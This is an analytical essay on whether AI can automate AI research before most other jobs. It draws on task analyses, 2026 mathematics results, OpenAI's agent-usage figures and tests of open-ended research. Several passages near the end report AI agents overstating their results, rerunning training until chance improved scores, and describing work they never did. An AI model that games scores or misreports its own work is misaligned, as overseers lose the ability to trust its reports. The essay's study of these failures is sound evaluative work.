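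Output figures also largely leave out military power. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that defence research raised business productivity within 15 years, possibly because so much of it is secret. Yet the US government has maintained a stock of defence research worth 2.7 per cent of annual output on average, because it wants better weapons. If one country automated research on weapons, hacking and chips before its rivals did, the balance of power could shift even if its national output hardly changed.

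A research lead isn't enough to win a long war, which also takes factories and people to run them. The lead also may not last, because rivals can steal or copy a design. Such spillovers make research more valuable to the world, but less so to a country trying to stay ahead.

Finally, an estimate of how much output eventually rises does not measure how quickly the world changes along the way. If automated research made technology advance ten times as fast, a legislature that takes three years to pass a law would face 30 years' worth of new technology in that time. Some of it could be dangerous, such as new weapons or pathogens.

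Broad automation could also change society faster than governments can respond, especially if millions of people lose their jobs. But voters would notice, and Erdil and Barnett expect waves of job losses to change public opinion well before AI transforms science. Automated research inside a few companies could go much further before anyone outside them had a reason to act.

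## Whether research can be automated before most other jobs

If AI can automate research only after it has automated nearly all other work, the two milestones will arrive together, and it will hardly matter which one forecasters track. Erdil and Barnett expect something close to this. In their essay for Epoch AI, they reject the idea that AI will automate science before other work, because research requires too many different abilities.

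### Fourteen tasks of a medical scientist

Their main example is the medical scientist. O*NET, a US government database of occupations, lists 14 tasks for the job and scores each for importance. Erdil and Barnett judged whether a person could do each task with abstract reasoning alone, meaning only language, logic or mathematics. This includes coding and writing reports. Six tasks passed:

- standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures
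- teaching doctors, students and technicians
- writing journal articles
- applying for grants
- helping to develop health and safety standards
- advising doctors and other researchers

Six of the scientist's 14 tasks passed. The eight that failed include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. Only one of the five most important tasks passed. The six make up 43 per cent of the tasks, or 40 per cent when each task is weighted by importance. If all 14 tasks took equal time and an AI did the six instantly while the other eight went no faster, the scientist would be only 1.75 times as productive.

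Erdil and Barnett had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that need someone to be physically present. They concluded that fully automating research would require AI that can operate ordinary software, work with a team, complete long projects and handle equipment. By the time AI can do all that, they argue, it will already have taken over many routine jobs.

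The reasoning-only test is too strict to show what AI can do now. Planning studies, developing new methods and investigating the cause of a disease all failed it, but scientists do much of this work at a desk, and AI agents can now use computers. Counting those three as computer work would raise the total from six to nine. GPT-4.5's categories separate computer work from physical work, but its labels are one model's guesses based on very short descriptions. For example, "Study animal and human health and physiological processes" could mean dissecting mice or analysing somebody else's scans.

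A bigger problem is that Erdil and Barnett didn't apply the same test to ordinary jobs. Nurses, cooks and electricians would probably do worse on it than medical scientists, because most of their work requires physical presence. The conclusion also compares *full* automation of research with automation of a large share of other jobs. Almost any occupation would come late by that standard. Bookkeeping, for example, might not be fully automated until AI had taken over a large share of all other work.

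The analysis is still a good reason to doubt that AI will fully automate medical research early. It applies much less to AI research, which involves no toxic chemicals or tissue samples.

### Why AI research might come early

AI research happens on computers, where employers can record it. AI companies also understand it better than any other job, so they can judge the results and see what their systems still get wrong. They can decide to automate it first, which makes their predictions that this will happen partly self-fulfilling.

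Researchers' high pay is another reason to automate research before most other jobs. If an AI worker costs $100,000 a year to run, replacing a researcher on $500,000 saves money but replacing a clerk on $40,000 doesn't. AI companies already spend heavily on automating research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which would come to nearly $6 million over a working year. Spending that much to automate a bookkeeper's job wouldn't make sense, because bookkeepers earn far less. Research has this advantage only while AI systems are expensive to run.

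AI research is also lightly regulated. A developer doesn't need a licence to let an agent change training code. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption lags far behind invention in fields where mistakes endanger people.

Research can tolerate a lot of failure. If 95 of an agent's 100 ideas are useless, a company can still use the other five, whereas a surgeon who failed that often would kill patients. This works only if somebody can tell the good ideas from the bad ones without spending much time or money.

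Erdil and Barnett think AI companies have a commercial incentive to automate office work before research. They expect these companies to earn more, for the foreseeable future, from systems that browse the web and operate office software than from systems that help scientists. That is a good reason to expect heavy investment in automating office work, but a company can sell office agents and still use its best systems for its own research.

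### What automated AI research would leave undone

An AI that did all of an AI company's research could improve its own software without being able to do any other job, so this loop of self-improvement could start long before AI had automated science as a whole. It is uncertain how long the loop could run on existing chips, but even a few rounds might produce systems that learn other kinds of research much more easily.

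Automating the thinking in research would still leave a great deal of physical work. Biologists would need people to keep cells alive, dose mice and recruit patients, and engineers would need people to cut the gears for a new gearbox and run them until they broke. Better AI could tell technicians which experiments to do, or design robots to replace them, but the number of technicians is limited and somebody would have to build the robots.

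Erdil and Barnett's objection is therefore much stronger against Karnofsky's original milestone, which covers all of science and technology, than against the later version, which covers only AI research. AI research would most plausibly be automated after much routine office work and before most manual work. An agent that can manage a month-long research project can probably also answer customers' emails, but it doesn't need to be able to rewire a house.

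### Mathematics went early

Events in 2026 provide some evidence that research can be automated before most other jobs. The clearest case is mathematics, where AI did the central work of the profession while people still did most ordinary jobs. A few years ago, people mocked AI models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the best systems are now superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. Within a few months, AI alone or people relying heavily on it solved dozens of these problems. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem of all.

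In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to one model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent of these were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

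This counts against the view that research will be automated last, but it is consistent with Erdil and Barnett's task analysis, which classes proving theorems as abstract reasoning. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof, but few other researchers have either advantage.

The results also show more about how well AI can solve problems than how well it can choose them. OpenAI selected the 4,000 problems, and Alpöge chose to work on the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns that AI is using up the supply of good open problems. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but very few problems teach mathematicians anything. If Tao is right, choosing worthwhile questions could become the bottleneck in mathematics.

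These results also haven't done much for the wider economy yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. Automating mathematics is impressive evidence of what AI can do, but it doesn't by itself start a loop in which revenue from discoveries pays for more researchers.

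### AI's share of the work inside AI companies

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's later estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help:

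| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. The rate also varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers probably give agents tasks they expect the agents to manage, so these rates may overstate how much of the whole job agents could do.

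Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's statement that its agents do three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, this figure measures how long agents run rather than what they achieve. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds a full day to the total. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its usage figures suggest, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

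OpenAI's other departments allow a rough comparison with ordinary office work. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the typical active user's output from Codex, its coding agent, grew by these multiples between November 2025 and June 2026:

| Department | Growth in use |
|---|---|
| Research | 56-fold |
| Customer support | 32-fold |
| Engineering | 27-fold |
| Legal | 13-fold |

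Codex use at OpenAI has grown by the largest multiple in research, but customer support comes second, so the growth extends to routine work. The multiples depend on how much each department used Codex at the start, and they don't show what share of any job AI has taken over. OpenAI's lawyers and support staff are also unusual because they work for a company that makes AI agents.

National employment figures would be a broader test, but they are a poor guide to which jobs AI *could* do first because they reflect what employers have decided to do. A hospital may keep its clerks for years after software could replace them, and hiring can also fall because of high interest rates or weak demand. If AI lets each researcher run ten times as many experiments, a company may want more researchers even though AI does most of the work. The figures would support Erdil and Barnett's prediction only if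 they showed large job losses in occupations where employers had handed the work to AI, and if those losses came before AI could do whole research projects.

### Checkable tasks and open-ended ones

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, mainly distinguish tasks whose success is easy to verify from open-ended ones, rather than research from ordinary jobs. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two types of task. Most tests of whether AI can improve itself use verifiable tasks, such as making a training program run faster. But a researcher also has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question and recognise when to start again.

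*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. Kirgis and colleagues then asked the researchers who wrote the papers to review the results. Ordinary peer review would have been less reliable. When NeurIPS tested its own process, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted.

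The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial data sets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats to the paper instead of fixing the research.

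Owen and Bye found similar weaknesses in a test for Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gains after an adjustment for speed. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports overstated their results. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short, so finding the right idea wasn't the only difficulty.

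These misleading reports weaken the argument that research tolerates failure. If people have to check every result carefully, 95 bad ideas out of 100 take a lot of work to rule out. The problem also occurs outside AI research. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers in fields including plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science, using research directions from scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. Most often, the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

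Erdil and Barnett were therefore right that research takes more than abstract reasoning, but the agents in these tests mainly needed better judgement, persistence and honesty about their results, rather than physical abilities. Many routine jobs require less judgement and persistence. A customer-support worker, for example, rarely has to decide that a week's work has been a dead end. This evidence somewhat supports the view that a lot of office work will be automated before research is fully automated.

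The evidence that a chasm exists is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own methods. A second model made nearly all the same mistakes, but both models are now out of date. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. To show that the chasm is growing, researchers would have to repeat the open-ended tests as models improve.

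Together, these studies cover mathematics with checkable proofs, engineering inside AI companies, and modest AI and science projects that an agent can attempt on a computer. They don't cover laboratory biology, clinical medicine or engineering that depends on physical prototypes. They include little beyond what the companies choose to publish about research at the largest scale, where one mistaken judgement can waste months of computing. None of the open-ended tests includes an ordinary job. A fairer test of whether research can be automated first would also give agents a week of an accountant's or office manager's work, and have the people who normally do that work grade the results just as strictly.
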